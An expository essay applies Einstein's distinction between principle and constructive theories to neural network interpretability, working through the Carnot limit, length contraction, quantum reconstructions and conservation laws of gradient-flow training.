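# Principle and constructive explanations in neural network interpretability: testing Einstein's distinction

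## Einstein's two kinds of theory and the two directions in interpretability

The distinction between principle and constructive theories comes from *What Is the Theory of Relativity?* (1919), a short article Albert Einstein wrote for *The Times* of London. A principle theory starts from well-confirmed general regularities and derives what any system obeying them must do. A constructive theory builds up a phenomenon from assumed parts and their laws.

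People who study neural networks, the trained programs behind most current AI, face a choice that looks similar to the one between Einstein's two kinds of physical theory. Much of the work in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside these programs, is reverse engineering, in which researchers work out what the pieces of a trained network do. Other researchers derive a network's internal structure from constraints and symmetries. A constraint is a condition that rules out some possible systems without specifying what the remaining ones consist of. A symmetry is a change that leaves a stated quantity or set of statistics the same.

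Nobody seems to have published an attempt to sort this work by Einstein's distinction, so the comparison tests an idea that is not yet established. The most similar idea is probably in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, where Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a "physics" of learning to go with the "biology" of taking networks apart.

### The article in *The Times*

On 6 November 1919, British astronomers presented measurements of starlight bending near the sun, which supported general relativity. According to the editors' note to Einstein's article, the subject drew so much interest that he agreed to explain his theory to the Berlin correspondent of *The Times*. The newspaper printed his article on 28 November.

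Before discussing relativity, Einstein distinguished two kinds of theory. Most theories in physics, he wrote, are constructive, meaning they are attempts to build a picture of complicated phenomena out of something relatively simple. His example was the kinetic theory of gases, which explains a gas's pressure, its heat and the way it spreads by the motion of its molecules. Principle theories start from something "not hypothetically constructed but empirically discovered". In thermodynamics, his example, physicists start from the impossibility of perpetual motion, which all experience supports, and deduce conditions that every process has to satisfy.

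Einstein credited constructive theories with "completeness, adaptability, and clearness", and principle theories with "logical perfection and security of the foundations". (The translation in *The Times* has "comprehensiveness" and "clarity".) He classed relativity as a principle theory because special relativity rests on two generalisations from experience. The laws of nature are the same for all observers in uniform motion relative to one another, and light in a vacuum travels at the same speed however its source is moving. He wrote that if a single conclusion from relativity proved wrong, physicists would have to give the theory up, because its logic was so tight that he saw no way to modify it without destroying the whole.

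Einstein wrote that when we say we understand a group of natural processes, we always mean that we have found a constructive theory of them. Philosophers still argue about whether a principle theory explains anything. For finding new theories, though, Einstein leaned toward principles. Weinstein (2012), in *Albert Einstein's Methodology*, quotes his later recollection that he had despaired of reaching the true laws "by means of constructive efforts based on known facts". He wanted a general principle like those of thermodynamics, and he had already compared the relativity principle to the second law in 1907.

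The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Einstein's Philosophy of Science* says that principles narrow the choice of models, because model builders with too few constraints have too many models to choose from. Einstein's work on light shows how a principle can come first and suggest what a system's parts are. In 1905 he used a general relation between the entropy of a state and its probability to infer that high-frequency radiation behaves as if it consisted of independent particles.

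The blogger allanolley898224, in *The Principled-Constructive theory distinction*, traces Einstein's distinction to an 1855 paper in which the Scottish physicist William Rankine separated "abstractive" from "hypothetical" methods of framing a theory. Einstein may have learned of it through the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who quoted Rankine at length.

### Heat, explained both ways

A heat engine takes heat from a hot source, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something colder. The fraction it turns into work can be at most 1 − Tc/Th, where Th and Tc are the hot and cold temperatures in kelvin. This limit goes back to the French engineer Sadi Carnot in the 1820s. Between 500 K and 300 K, it is 1 − 300/500, or 40%.

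The argument for a limit does not depend on how the engine works. Suppose an engine could run at 50% efficiency between those temperatures. From 100 joules of heat, it would produce 50 joules of work and release the other 50 joules to the cold side. That work could drive an ideal 40% engine in reverse, as a heat pump, which would take 75 joules from the cold side and deliver 125 to the hot side. Together, the two machines would move 25 joules from the cold side to the hot side without any outside work. Another 40% engine could then turn 10 of those 25 joules into work and return the rest to the cold side, so all the work would come from the cold side's heat. A ship with such a machine could cross the ocean using only heat from the water. That is a form of perpetual motion, so the 50% engine cannot exist.

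The same reasoning shows that all ideal (perfectly reversible) engines working between the same two temperatures, Th (hot) and Tc (cold), must have the same efficiency. Otherwise, one could drive another backwards and the pair would produce work with no net heat from the hot source. The efficiency is the same whether the cylinder holds steam, air or any other substance. It depends only on the temperatures, and physicists define the absolute temperature scale so that it equals 1 − Tc/Th.

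What the argument cannot deliver is anything specific to steam or air, such as how hard the gas pushes on the piston. For that one can turn to the kinetic theory. Take a cubical box of side L that contains N molecules, each of mass m, and follow one molecule as it bounces between two opposite walls with speed v_x in that direction. Each time it hits a given wall it reverses, which transfers momentum 2mv_x, and it returns after a time 2L/v_x. Its average force on the wall is therefore mv_x²/L. Add up all the molecules, divide by the wall's area L², and note that motion in the three directions is on average the same. The pressure is then

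p = Nm⟨v²⟩ / 3V,

where V is the volume of the box and ⟨v²⟩ the average squared speed. If temperature measures the average energy of motion per molecule, so that ½m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT with k a constant of nature, this becomes the familiar gas law pV = NkT.

This derivation depends on what the molecules are like. It treats them as points that exert no force on one another, and real gases deviate from the law at high pressure. In 1873, the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected the law by giving the molecules some size and a weak mutual attraction. He kept the molecular picture but had to revise its details, whereas the Carnot limit has never needed revision.

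Felline (2018) points out in *Quantum theory is not only about information* that the two theories also need different kinds of evidence. Experience already gives the ban on perpetual motion all the support it needs. The existence of molecules was a guess, which would have been ad hoc if it accounted only for the facts that prompted it. The guess gained much support when several unrelated ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, gave the same answer.

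### What there is to explain in a network

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative values with zero. The numbers that the network computes along the way are called activations, and they change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

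Training sets the weights. It usually begins with random values, measures how badly the network does on example data (this measure is the loss), and then nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. In symbols, one step of the simplest version is

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old),

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η for the size of the step. After a great many such steps the network may translate French or write software. People chose the architecture (the layout of the layers), the data and the loss. Nobody chose the method by which the finished network does its job.

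An experimenter can record every weight and activation in a network, and Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding it to complexity rather than opacity. A complete list of the multiplications behind one answer is nearly useless, much as a list of molecular positions would be for understanding a steam engine.

So researchers look for larger units, such as features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. If a layer produces a thousand numbers, for example, they define a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and French text may shift that point in a consistent direction. A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation.

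Researchers check such a claim with interventions, in which they change an internal activation and observe the effect on the output. They might switch a component off (ablation) or paste in the activation it had on a different input (activation patching). An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticize many studies for showing only that a part matters. They cite work on how language models recall facts, in which locating the layers that carry a fact was a poor guide to where it could be edited.

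Molecules were hypothetical when physicists built the kinetic theory of gases, whereas a network's weights are known. Features and circuits, however, are hypotheses about how to group known numbers, and a circuit explanation resembles a constructive theory at the level of these hypotheses.

Knowing a network's smallest parts also removes one of Einstein's reasons for wanting principles, which was that they let physics advance while the constructive theory is still missing. Quantum physics offers a similar case. *Operational Theories as Structural Realism* (2022) discusses physicists who derive quantum mechanics from general principles about information even though a detailed microscopic theory already exists. It concludes that such principle theories need a new justification, and principle theories of networks presumably do too.

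### Two contrasts that are easy to confuse

Interpretability researchers already distinguish bottom-up from top-down work, which sounds like Einstein's distinction. Bottom-up interpretability explains behaviour by identifying a network's parts and how they interact. Top-down interpretability starts from a whole-network property, a constraint or a behaviour and works towards the internals. Some writing on Einstein makes it easy to equate top-down with principle and bottom-up with constructive. *Einstein, Free Creations, and His Worldly Cloister* (2025) describes principle theories as top-down, and Weinstein (2025), in *Einstein Was Not a Flat Physicalist*, calls the constructive strategy bottom-up.

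But top-down and bottom-up concern the level at which an explanation starts, while principle and constructive concern what it is derived from. *Representation Engineering*, which did much to make "top-down" a label in interpretability, shows the difference. In it, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) studied things like honesty in language models without tracing neurons and circuits. They gave a model prompts that should bring out the concept, recorded its activations and fitted a simple linear model to find the direction that tracked the concept. They could also use such directions to change how the model behaved. Their methods improved accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

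This is top-down by any definition, but it isn't a principle theory, because Zou and colleagues deduced nothing from a general law. They found the direction by measurement, and would need a new measurement for another concept or model.

Conversely, reasoning from a principle can start at the bottom. When two molecules collide, conservation of momentum restricts how they can fly apart, whatever forces act between them.

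### Optimality explanations

Optimality explanations, which neuroscientists often call normative theories, don't fit comfortably into either of Einstein's classes. They derive a system's structure by assuming that the system is the best solution to a stated problem. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) describes the method as writing a goal as a mathematical function, adding the constraints the system has to work under, and calculating the best achievable design. If the brain or the eye looks like that design, the calculation offers a reason why.

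Such an explanation resembles a principle theory in that it mentions no mechanism, but its starting point is much weaker. The principle that perpetual motion never happens is about as well confirmed as anything in science, whereas the claim that an organ is the best possible is a hypothesis, and sometimes a false one. It is false of the mammalian eye, for example, where the light-sensitive cells sit at the back of the retina, behind the nerve fibers, and the fibers have to leave through a hole that creates a blind spot.

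The assumption is somewhat better supported for neural networks, because training does push a known quantity down. But training may not reach the lowest possible value, and more than one internal structure might achieve it. It seems best to treat optimality as a possible third kind and see whether the cases require it.

### Three questions for sorting an explanation

1. Does it start from regularities or from parts?
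2. Would it hold if the parts were different?
3. Does one failed prediction sink it, or only call for a repair?

The first question is closest to what Einstein wrote. Felline reads Einstein's distinction as strictly about a theory's basic assumptions and how one reasons from them, and not directly about explanation or causation. She answers the objection that every theory has principles of some sort by counting only generalisations from experience, which excludes "the atom is built like a small solar system", however general it sounds. For networks, this means asking whether a supposed principle is a pattern observed across many networks, a theorem about the training procedure, or just a hopeful assumption. A theorem is an awkward case because it is more secure than an observation but may hold only for an idealised network.

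The second question draws on a point Weinstein stresses, that many different constructive theories can satisfy the same principle. The Carnot limit passes this test easily, but the simple gas law fails once the molecules start to attract one another. In a network, researchers can vary the architecture, the random starting weights or the order of the training data, and look for an invariant, a quantity or structure that stays the same under that change. This is much easier than swapping the molecules in a gas, so the second question is the most useful of the three in practice.

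On the third question, Einstein's remark about a single wrong conclusion concerned only relativity. Weinstein extends it to principle theories in general and adds that constructive theories allow piecemeal changes, which is a fair reading of "adaptability" but goes further than Einstein's article. Einstein also accepted, following Duhem, that experiments test whole bodies of theory and never one hypothesis alone. If an engine seemed to run at 45% efficiency between 500 K and 300 K, physicists would check the thermometers and look for a hidden source of heat long before they doubted thermodynamics. The two kinds of theory differ in degree: after ruling out such errors, physicists could still adjust several parts of the kinetic theory to fit a conflicting result, but the Carnot limit has no adjustable parts.

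Optimality explanations do badly on this question. If a system falls short of the calculated best design, one can nearly always add a hidden penalty to the goal that makes the system optimal again, as the neuroscience paper acknowledges. Unless somebody can measure that penalty separately, the explanation can no longer be refuted.

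## Length contraction: one effect explained from principles and from forces

A metre rod that flies past lengthwise at 0.6 of the speed of light measures only 0.8 m. Physicists call this effect length contraction, and the general rule is

L = L₀ √(1 − v²/c²),

where L₀ is the length that someone travelling with the rod would measure, v is the rod's speed and c the speed of light. At v = 0.6c, the square root is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8.

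The Carnot limit and the gas law are different results, so comparing them makes it hard to say whether one kind of theory explains better than the other. Length contraction is a single result that has been derived both ways. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz derived it from the forces that hold matter together, and Einstein later derived it from two principles.

### The derivation from principles

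Suppose a train moves at 0.6c and carries two metre rods joined at a right angle, one pointing along the track and the other straight up. A lamp at the corner flashes, and light runs along each rod to a mirror at the far end and back. For a passenger, the rods are at rest, so by the light principle both round trips take the same time and the two pulses return to the corner together. An observer on the platform must agree, because the two arrivals happen at the same place and moment.

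By the same principle, light also travels at c for the observer on the platform, which is about 0.3 m per nanosecond. The train covers 0.18 m per nanosecond. While one pulse climbs the upright rod, the mirror at the top moves forward, so the pulse follows a slanted path. If the climb takes a time t, Pythagoras's theorem gives

(0.3t)² = (0.18t)² + 1²,

so t is 4.17 nanoseconds and the round trip takes 8.33.

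The other pulse first travels towards a mirror that is moving away from it, so the gap between them closes by only 0.12 m per nanosecond. On the way back, the corner moves towards the pulse, and the gap closes by 0.48 m per nanosecond. If the rod is L metres long when measured from the platform, the round trip takes L/0.12 + L/0.48 = 10.42L nanoseconds. The pulses return together, so 10.42L = 8.33 and L = 0.8.

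This calculation assumes that the upright rod still measures 1 m on the platform, which follows from the relativity principle. If motion also made rods shorter crosswise, an upright rod on the train could scratch a mark below the top of an identical rod on the platform as it passed. For the passenger, though, the platform's rod is the one that moves, so it should scratch the train's rod below the top instead, and both cannot happen. Brown and Pooley (2004), in *Minkowski space-time*, stress that Einstein's 1905 derivation had a similar step. The constant speed of light left an unknown scale factor in his equations, and to remove it he had to use the relativity principle a second time, along with the assumption that space is alike in all directions.

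The argument does not depend on whether the rod is steel or glass. The effect is also mutual, since the passenger measures a metre rod lying along the platform as 0.8 m long.

### The derivation from forces

Albert Michelson and Edward Morley also used two perpendicular paths for light in an 1887 experiment. Most physicists then believed that light was a wave in a medium called the ether. The Earth's motion through the ether should have made light take longer along one path than the other, but Michelson and Morley found no such difference.

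In 1889 the Irish physicist George FitzGerald suggested that objects change size as they move through the ether. Strauch (2025), in *On Bell's Dynamical Route to Special Relativity*, describes how a calculation by Oliver Heaviside inspired FitzGerald. Heaviside had shown in 1888 that the strength of a moving charge's electric field varies with direction. At 0.6c, and at a given distance from the charge, the field is 0.64 times as strong straight ahead as it would be if the charge were at rest, and 1.25 times as strong to the sides. FitzGerald reasoned that if the forces between molecules changed in a similar way, a moving body would settle into a different shape.

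Lorentz had the same idea independently in 1892 and spent the next decade developing it. In his theory, the arm of the apparatus that points along the motion really gets shorter, by just enough to hide the effect Michelson and Morley were looking for.

Heaviside's result applied to electric forces, and nobody knew what held a solid together. Lorentz therefore had to assume that the forces between molecules changed with motion just as electric forces do. By 1904 he had also assumed that electrons contract and that their mass is entirely electromagnetic. Strauch cites the historian Gerald Holton, who counted eleven separate hypotheses.

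Physicists can now do a version of this calculation with far fewer assumptions and no ether. In 1976 John Bell proposed a simple case, a single electron circling a nucleus that slowly speeds up, and Strauch solves it with ordinary equations of motion. Write γ for 1/√(1 − v²/c²), which is 1.25 at 0.6c. Let ξ be the electron's distance from the nucleus along the direction of motion and y its distance across it. When the nucleus is at rest, the electron follows a circle of radius r₀. When the nucleus moves, the lopsided field allows an orbit on which

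γ²ξ² + y² = r₀².

This is a circle squashed along the direction of motion to 1/γ, or 0.8, of its former width.

The orbit also slows down. If the electron circles slowly compared with light, its equations of motion are

mγ³ · (acceleration along) = −kγ · ξ

mγ · (acceleration across) = −(k/γ) · y,

where m is the electron's mass and k measures the pull of the nucleus at rest. In both directions, the acceleration for a given displacement is 1/γ² = 0.64 of what it was, so the electron circles at √0.64 = 0.8 of its former frequency. The causes differ, however. Along the motion, the electron's resistance to acceleration has nearly doubled while the pull has grown by only a quarter. Across the motion, a magnetic force cancels part of the electric pull.

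Strauch also simulated the acceleration itself, up to 0.98c. The orbit of a tightly bound electron shrank smoothly to about a fifth of its original width, as the formula predicts. The orbit of a weakly bound electron also shrank, but it wobbled because the acceleration was too rough for it. Einstein's principles give the length of a rod that has reached its new speed undamaged, but they don't predict such wobbles or whether the acceleration will damage the rod.

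Bell's atom is unrealistic because it ignores quantum mechanics and the radiation that a circling electron would give off. A more serious worry is that one of the main ingredients in the explanation from forces, the correct rule for the electron's resistance to acceleration, historically came from the explanation from principles. Max Planck found the rule in 1906 by building on Einstein's principles, although Strauch points to a recent argument that reaches it without them.

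### Why Einstein chose principles

By 1904, Lorentz had adjusted his theory so that no experiment should reveal motion through the ether, so Einstein's objection was not that its predictions were false. According to Brown and Pooley, he was troubled that physicists had no sound account of why matter is stable at all, and his own proposal that light comes in particles had made the confusion worse. Bub (2018), in *Quantum Mechanics is About Quantum Information*, quotes Einstein's recollection that soon after 1900 he saw that neither mechanics nor electrodynamics could be exactly right. He despaired of constructive efforts at that point, because a theory of the rod would have had to rest on laws he already believed to be false.

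Einstein did not think the principles were enough, though. In a 1908 letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld, which Brown and Pooley quote, he compared relativity to thermodynamics as it stood before Ludwig Boltzmann explained entropy in terms of probability. He wrote that a physical theory is satisfactory only when it builds its structures from "elementary foundations". This fits his 1919 remark that understanding a group of processes means having a constructive theory of them.

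Einstein was also bothered by his treatment of rods and clocks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, criticism from Hermann Weyl and Wolfgang Pauli in the late 1910s pushed him to admit that this treatment was a provisional compromise. In his autobiographical notes of 1949, he wrote that the theory treats rods and clocks as separate from all other things, when they should be solutions of the basic equations, like any other collection of atoms.

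### Which account explains the contraction?

Harvey Brown, a philosopher of physics at Oxford, thinks that only the forces explain length contraction. Brown and Pooley grant that Einstein's derivation validly shows that rods have to contract if both principles are true. But they think the behavior of rods and clocks explains why all observers measure the same speed for light, rather than the other way around. Philosophers often make this kind of point with a flagpole. One can calculate its height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Redžić (2010), in *Length contraction puzzle solved?*, similarly complains that the simplicity of Einstein's derivation has led people to mistake it for the root of the effect.

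Brown and Pooley argue that if stable bodies exist, they contract as long as the laws that govern their parts are Lorentz covariant, which means that the laws keep the same form for all observers in uniform motion. Any further detail about the forces inside a rod would be irrelevant. But a symmetry of the laws is not a part of the rod, and Brown and Pooley concede that one might hesitate to call this explanation constructive. By the definitions in Einstein's article, it seems closer to a mixture of principle and constructive explanation. A detailed model is needed to answer a different question, why stable bodies exist in the first place.

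The historian of physics Michel Janssen defends the more usual view. He and Yuri Balashov argued in 2003 that Lorentz's approach leaves a coincidence unexplained. Every kind of force has to change with motion in exactly the same way, or rods of different materials would contract by different amounts. If the laws governing these forces all reflect the structure of one spacetime, that structure explains why they share the same symmetry.

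Janssen (2008), in *Drawing the Line Between Kinematics and Dynamics in Special Relativity*, extends the case to three other effects that Lorentz had explained by forces. One comes from an experiment by Hippolyte Fizeau, who sent light through flowing water. Light moves through still water at c/n, where n is about 4/3. If the water flows at speed v in the same direction, the light gains only about 0.44v. Lorentz explained this by the response of the electrons in the water. In relativity, it follows from the rule for combining any two velocities:

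(c/n + v) / (1 + v/nc) ≈ c/n + v(1 − 1/n²).

With n = 4/3, the last bracket is 7/16, or about 0.44. The same sum would hold for a particle moving through the water at c/n, so the explanation does not use the electrons' response to light.

Janssen's second case is that an electron's mass seems to grow with its speed, which physicists had tried to derive from models of the electron's structure. The third is an experiment by Frederick Trouton and Henry Noble, who hung up a charged capacitor to see whether the Earth's motion would twist it, and found that it did not. Janssen concludes that relativity is preferable to the parts of Lorentz's theory it replaced because it shows that all these effects are kinematical, meaning that they follow from how measurements of space and time are related, whatever the system. According to *Reconsidering Relativistic Causality* (2007), Brown worries that people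 take "kinematical" to mean that an effect needs no explanation from forces.

Brown and Pooley reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, and they are content to leave the coincidence of the laws' shared symmetry unexplained. They also doubt that spacetime can explain it. Balashov and Janssen had been criticising a theory by the philosopher William Lane Craig, in which space and time are as Newton described them but the laws of matter are still Lorentz covariant. If that theory is coherent, the structure of spacetime does not by itself force the laws to match it, and anyone who uses spacetime to explain the symmetry needs to say how it could influence the laws. This seems a good objection to treating spacetime as a hidden mechanism, but a weaker objection to the idea that a principle can explain without one.

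The philosopher Marc Lange has developed that idea. He thinks some explanations work by showing that a result could not have been otherwise. In one of his examples, a mother fails to share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children. She would fail however she handed them out, because 23 is not divisible by 3. Lange thinks the relativity principle may limit the possible force laws in a similar way, so that it would have held even if the forces had been different. He also disputes the common reading of Einstein. *Defending the Quantum Reconstruction Program* (Berghofer, 2024) cites him for evidence that Einstein believed special relativity had explanatory power.

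Later physics gives Lange's view some support. In 1905 physicists knew of gravity and electromagnetism but not the strong and weak nuclear forces, which turned out to have the same symmetry. This would have been a surprise if the principle had only summed up the forces already studied. Brown and Pooley could answer that scientists often extend well-tested regularities to new cases before they can explain them. So the evidence gives more reason to trust the principle than to accept a particular explanation of why it is true.

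Part of the disagreement also goes away when two questions are separated. The first is why two observers assign different lengths to the same rod. Brown and Pooley accept a purely geometrical answer, which is that the observers disagree about which events are simultaneous and so mark the positions of the rod's two ends at different pairs of moments. The second is why a single observer finds that two otherwise identical rods, one at rest and one moving, differ in length. Brown and Pooley bring in forces to answer this second question.

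### Three readings of Einstein's distinction

Some of the argument about Einstein himself comes from running several claims together. Weinstein separates three:

- The methodological claim is that principles limit which models of the parts are worth considering.
- The epistemic claim is that principle theories are unusually secure, because they rest on broad regularities and not on guesses about hidden parts.
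- The metaphysical claim is that constructive theories describe a deeper level of reality, while principle theories only describe its surface.

According to Weinstein, Einstein accepted the methodological claim and, with qualifications, the epistemic one, but did not accept the metaphysical one. His qualification was that he trusted thermodynamics only within the domain where its concepts apply. Weinstein is arguing against Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker, two philosophers who use Einstein's terms to defend the view that only the microscopic state of the world is fundamentally real. She also quotes Janssen, who thinks Einstein was mainly describing two strategies for finding new theories. A physicist can build a concrete model or look for constraints on such models.

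Weinstein's list is useful, but it leaves out the claim Brown and Pooley care about most, that constructive theories explain better. Einstein's letter to Sommerfeld and his article in *The Times* both suggest that he believed this, at least when he wrote them. Someone can believe it without accepting the metaphysical claim, just as they can think that molecules explain pressure without thinking that pressure is less real than molecules. Weinstein also says that Einstein's principles are not things to be explained, which is hard to reconcile with Einstein's comparison of relativity to thermodynamics before Boltzmann.

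For neural networks, the methodological claim probably matters most. A constraint could save researchers from testing circuits that a network cannot contain. But such a constraint is only as secure as the evidence for it, and a constraint on networks will rarely have nearly as much support as the ban on perpetual motion.

### When the parts are already known

Einstein relied on principles because nobody in 1905 could write down the correct laws for the matter in a metre rod. This is the first large difference from neural networks, whose weights and rules are all known. Interpretability would have no use for principles if they served only to make progress while the parts are unknown.

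The closest precedent in physics is the attempt to reconstruct quantum theory from principles. Physicists have had the mathematics of quantum theory since the 1920s, and it works extremely well. It represents a system's state by a vector in a Hilbert space, an abstract space that usually has complex numbers as coordinates. Textbooks mostly assert this. Carlo Rovelli in 1996 and Anton Zeilinger in 1999 proposed deriving it from simple physical principles, and both took special relativity as their model. As Berghofer points out, Lorentz had the equations of special relativity before Einstein. Einstein added a derivation from principles whose physical meaning was clear.

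To reconstruct quantum theory, physicists typically define a large family of possible theories, each of which assigns probabilities to the results of measurements. They then choose a few principles and prove that quantum theory is the only member of the family that satisfies all of them. Lucien Hardy published the first successful modern example in 2001, with five axioms. Emily Adlam explains in *Operational Theories as Structural Realism* that classical physics satisfies four of them. The fifth requires a continuous, reversible path between any two pure states, which are states that are not random mixtures of others. A quantum bit can pass continuously from 0 to 1 through other pure states, but a classical bit has no pure states besides 0 and 1. Without the word "continuous" in the fifth axiom, classical physics would satisfy all five.

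Adlam notes that by Einstein's standards this work goes in the wrong direction, from a constructive theory to principles. The reconstructions also leave out, by design, what the systems are, whereas Einstein's principles were about the behaviour of physical things.

Harvey Brown and Christopher Timpson have raised the related objection that constructive theories are more fundamental, so special relativity is a poor model to copy. Berghofer replies that special relativity is a great success, so giving quantum theory the same kind of foundation would be a success too, whatever Einstein thought about explanation. Berghofer adds that Einstein may have expected a constructive theory to replace relativity, but none has, and that one could question whether physics must ultimately describe things at all.

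The first of these replies seems right. The second is weaker than it looks, because physicists eventually learned, at least in outline, what holds a metre rod together, which is much of what Brown wanted. The third depends on disputes about quantum theory that have no obvious counterpart in neural networks, where nobody doubts that the weights exist.

The best defence of the reconstructions is that they explain why nature follows the rules of quantum theory and not some others, whereas the standard mathematics only lets physicists calculate what a quantum system will do. Similarly, a network's weights determine everything it computes, but they do not show whether another training run would have produced the same internal structure, or which features of the data or architecture were responsible for it.

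Looking for principles is risky when one already knows the answer. Adlam illustrates this with two silly axioms, which use any two rival theories, A and B. The first axiom is that the true theory is either A or quantum theory, and the second is that it is either B or quantum theory. Together they single out quantum theory, but nobody learns anything from them. More respectable axioms can have a milder version of this problem. In a 2013 reconstruction, Lluís Masanes and colleagues assumed, along with two other principles, that there is a basic unit of information in which one can encode the state of any system. They derived quantum theory from these principles, but one can also derive the unit from quantum theory, so the mathematics does not determine which explains the other.

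There are now several reconstructions. Berghofer sees them as complementary and points out that special relativity also has more than one starting point. Adlam prefers to treat them as competing hypotheses about which constraints are basic, because that gives physicists something to look for. If the unit of information is basic, theories that replace quantum theory should have it too, but there is no reason to expect that if it is only a by-product of quantum theory.

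Her approach applies fairly well to neural networks. A researcher who has analyzed a network can nearly always think of a principle that would have led to what they found. To show that the principle explains anything, they would have to use it to predict the structure of networks that nobody has examined yet, including how that structure should change with the training data or the architecture.

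## Conserved quantities in training: exact laws that follow from the architecture

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that continuous symmetries in physics imply conserved quantities. For example, the total momentum of an isolated system stays constant because the laws of motion are the same everywhere. Similarly, if a neural network's weights can change continuously without affecting its output, an idealised version of training usually keeps some combination of those weights constant. This is probably the closest formal match to a physical principle that anyone has found in neural networks.

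### Two weights

Take a network with one input, one hidden neuron, one output and no nonlinearity. It multiplies the input x by a weight a and then by a weight b:

f(x) = b·a·x.

Suppose the correct output is always 6x, so training should bring the product ab to 6. A suitable loss is L = ½(ab − 6)². If g = ab − 6 is the error in the product, the derivative of the loss is gb with respect to a and ga with respect to b.

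The idealisation is to make the training steps infinitely small, so that the weights slide continuously down the slope of the loss. Researchers call this gradient flow. The weights then obey

da/dt = −gb and db/dt = −ga,

and the rate of change of a² − b² is

2a(−gb) − 2b(−ga) = 0.

So a² − b² keeps its initial value, which is enough to work out where training ends. If a starts at 2 and b at 1, then a² − b² = 3 throughout training. At the end, ab = 6 too, and the only positive numbers that satisfy both equations are a ≈ 2.77 and b ≈ 2.16. Infinitely many other pairs multiply to 6, including 3 and 2, but gradient flow cannot reach them from this start.

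The law follows from a symmetry, since multiplying a by any positive number c and dividing b by c leaves the output unchanged. Raising c slightly above 1 shifts the weights in the direction (a, −b). The loss does not change in that direction, so gradient flow has no component along it. Because a² − b² rises fastest in that same direction, gradient flow cannot change a² − b².

The analogy with physics is imperfect because a force sets an object's acceleration, whereas in gradient flow the slope of the loss sets the velocity of the weights. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, identify this as the underlying difference between the two subjects. They also point out that a symmetry of the loss need not be a symmetry of training. The weights 4 and ½ compute the same function as 2 and 1, but their product initially moves towards 6 more than three times as fast, and they end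 near 4.22 and 1.42. Similarly, when Tanaka and Kunin rescaled the starting weights of VGG11, an image classifier, without changing the initial loss, the loss took a different course during training.

### Laws for larger networks

In a network of any depth without nonlinearities, gradient flow conserves a whole matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers,

W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the earlier and later layer, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. With one weight per layer, this is a² − b² again. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, brought this kind of result under a general theorem and applied it to parts that most modern networks contain. Later work added attention, the component that lets a language model relate each word to others. It compares a "query" from one word with a "key" from another, and only the product of the query matrix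 Q and the key matrix K affects the comparison.

| Component | Change that leaves the output the same | What gradient flow conserves |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron, which replaces negative values with zero | Multiply its incoming weights by c > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by c | Sum of squared incoming weights minus sum of squared outgoing weights |
| Batch normalisation, which gives a neuron's values a standard mean and spread | Multiply the incoming weights by c > 0 | Sum of squared incoming weights |
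| Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | Add the same number to every score | For each input to the scores, the sum of its weights |
| Attention | Multiply Q by a matrix and undo this in K | QᵀQ − KᵀK |

In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) prove that every conservation law comes from a symmetry, but not every symmetry gives a conservation law. Their example is a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, which has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent laws. The symmetry without a law of its own is a rotation that mixes the two hidden neurons. Gradient flow can never move the weights directly along this rotation, but moves in other directions can add up to it, just as a driver who can't slide a car sideways can still get it into a parking space.

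Nguyen and Montúfar also prove that the known laws for attention are complete, meaning that no other independent law holds for all data. Their proof covers grouped-query attention, which is common in current language models and lets several sets of queries share one set of keys. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) extends the theory to training with momentum, where each step also depends on earlier ones.

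### What real training does to the laws

Real training takes steps of some finite size η. One step changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga. Squaring these and subtracting gives

(new a)² − (new b)² = (1 − η²g²)(a² − b²).

With η = 0.1, the first step takes a from 2 to 2.4 and b from 1 to 1.8, so a² − b² falls from 3 to 2.52. By the end of training, the weights settle near 2.71 and 2.21, and a² − b² is about 2.45, 18% below its initial value. With steps a tenth as large, it falls by only about 1%, so the ideal law is a good approximation for small steps.

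Larger steps can make the weights overshoot and bounce from one side of a valley in the loss to the other. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, uses the same factor to show that these oscillations push a and b towards each other. The reason training can end up somewhere more balanced is that gradient descent can only settle where the curvature of the loss is at most 2/η. In the two-weight network, the curvature at a solution is a² + b², which is smallest when the weights are equal. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, turn this into a limit on the final imbalance. For a target product of 6, it is

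|a² − b²| ≤ 2√(1/η² − 36).

With η = 0.165, the limit is about 1.71, so a network whose imbalance starts at 3 has to lose more than 40% of this "conserved" quantity before it can settle. In three simulations with a target of 1, the imbalance fell to the limit and stopped there.

This matters outside toy examples because, as Simon and colleagues describe, the curvature in typical networks rises to about 2/η during full-batch training and then stays near that value. But the imbalance shrinks so neatly here partly because there are only two weights. When Hofmann replaces the weight a with a list of weights, the equation gains a second term that can increase the imbalance.

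Kunin and colleagues tested their equations on VGG-16, an image classifier with more than 14 million weights. They corrected the equations for finite steps and for weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The corrected equations matched the measured values almost perfectly. In one version of the network, the equations covered 12,751 combinations of weights.

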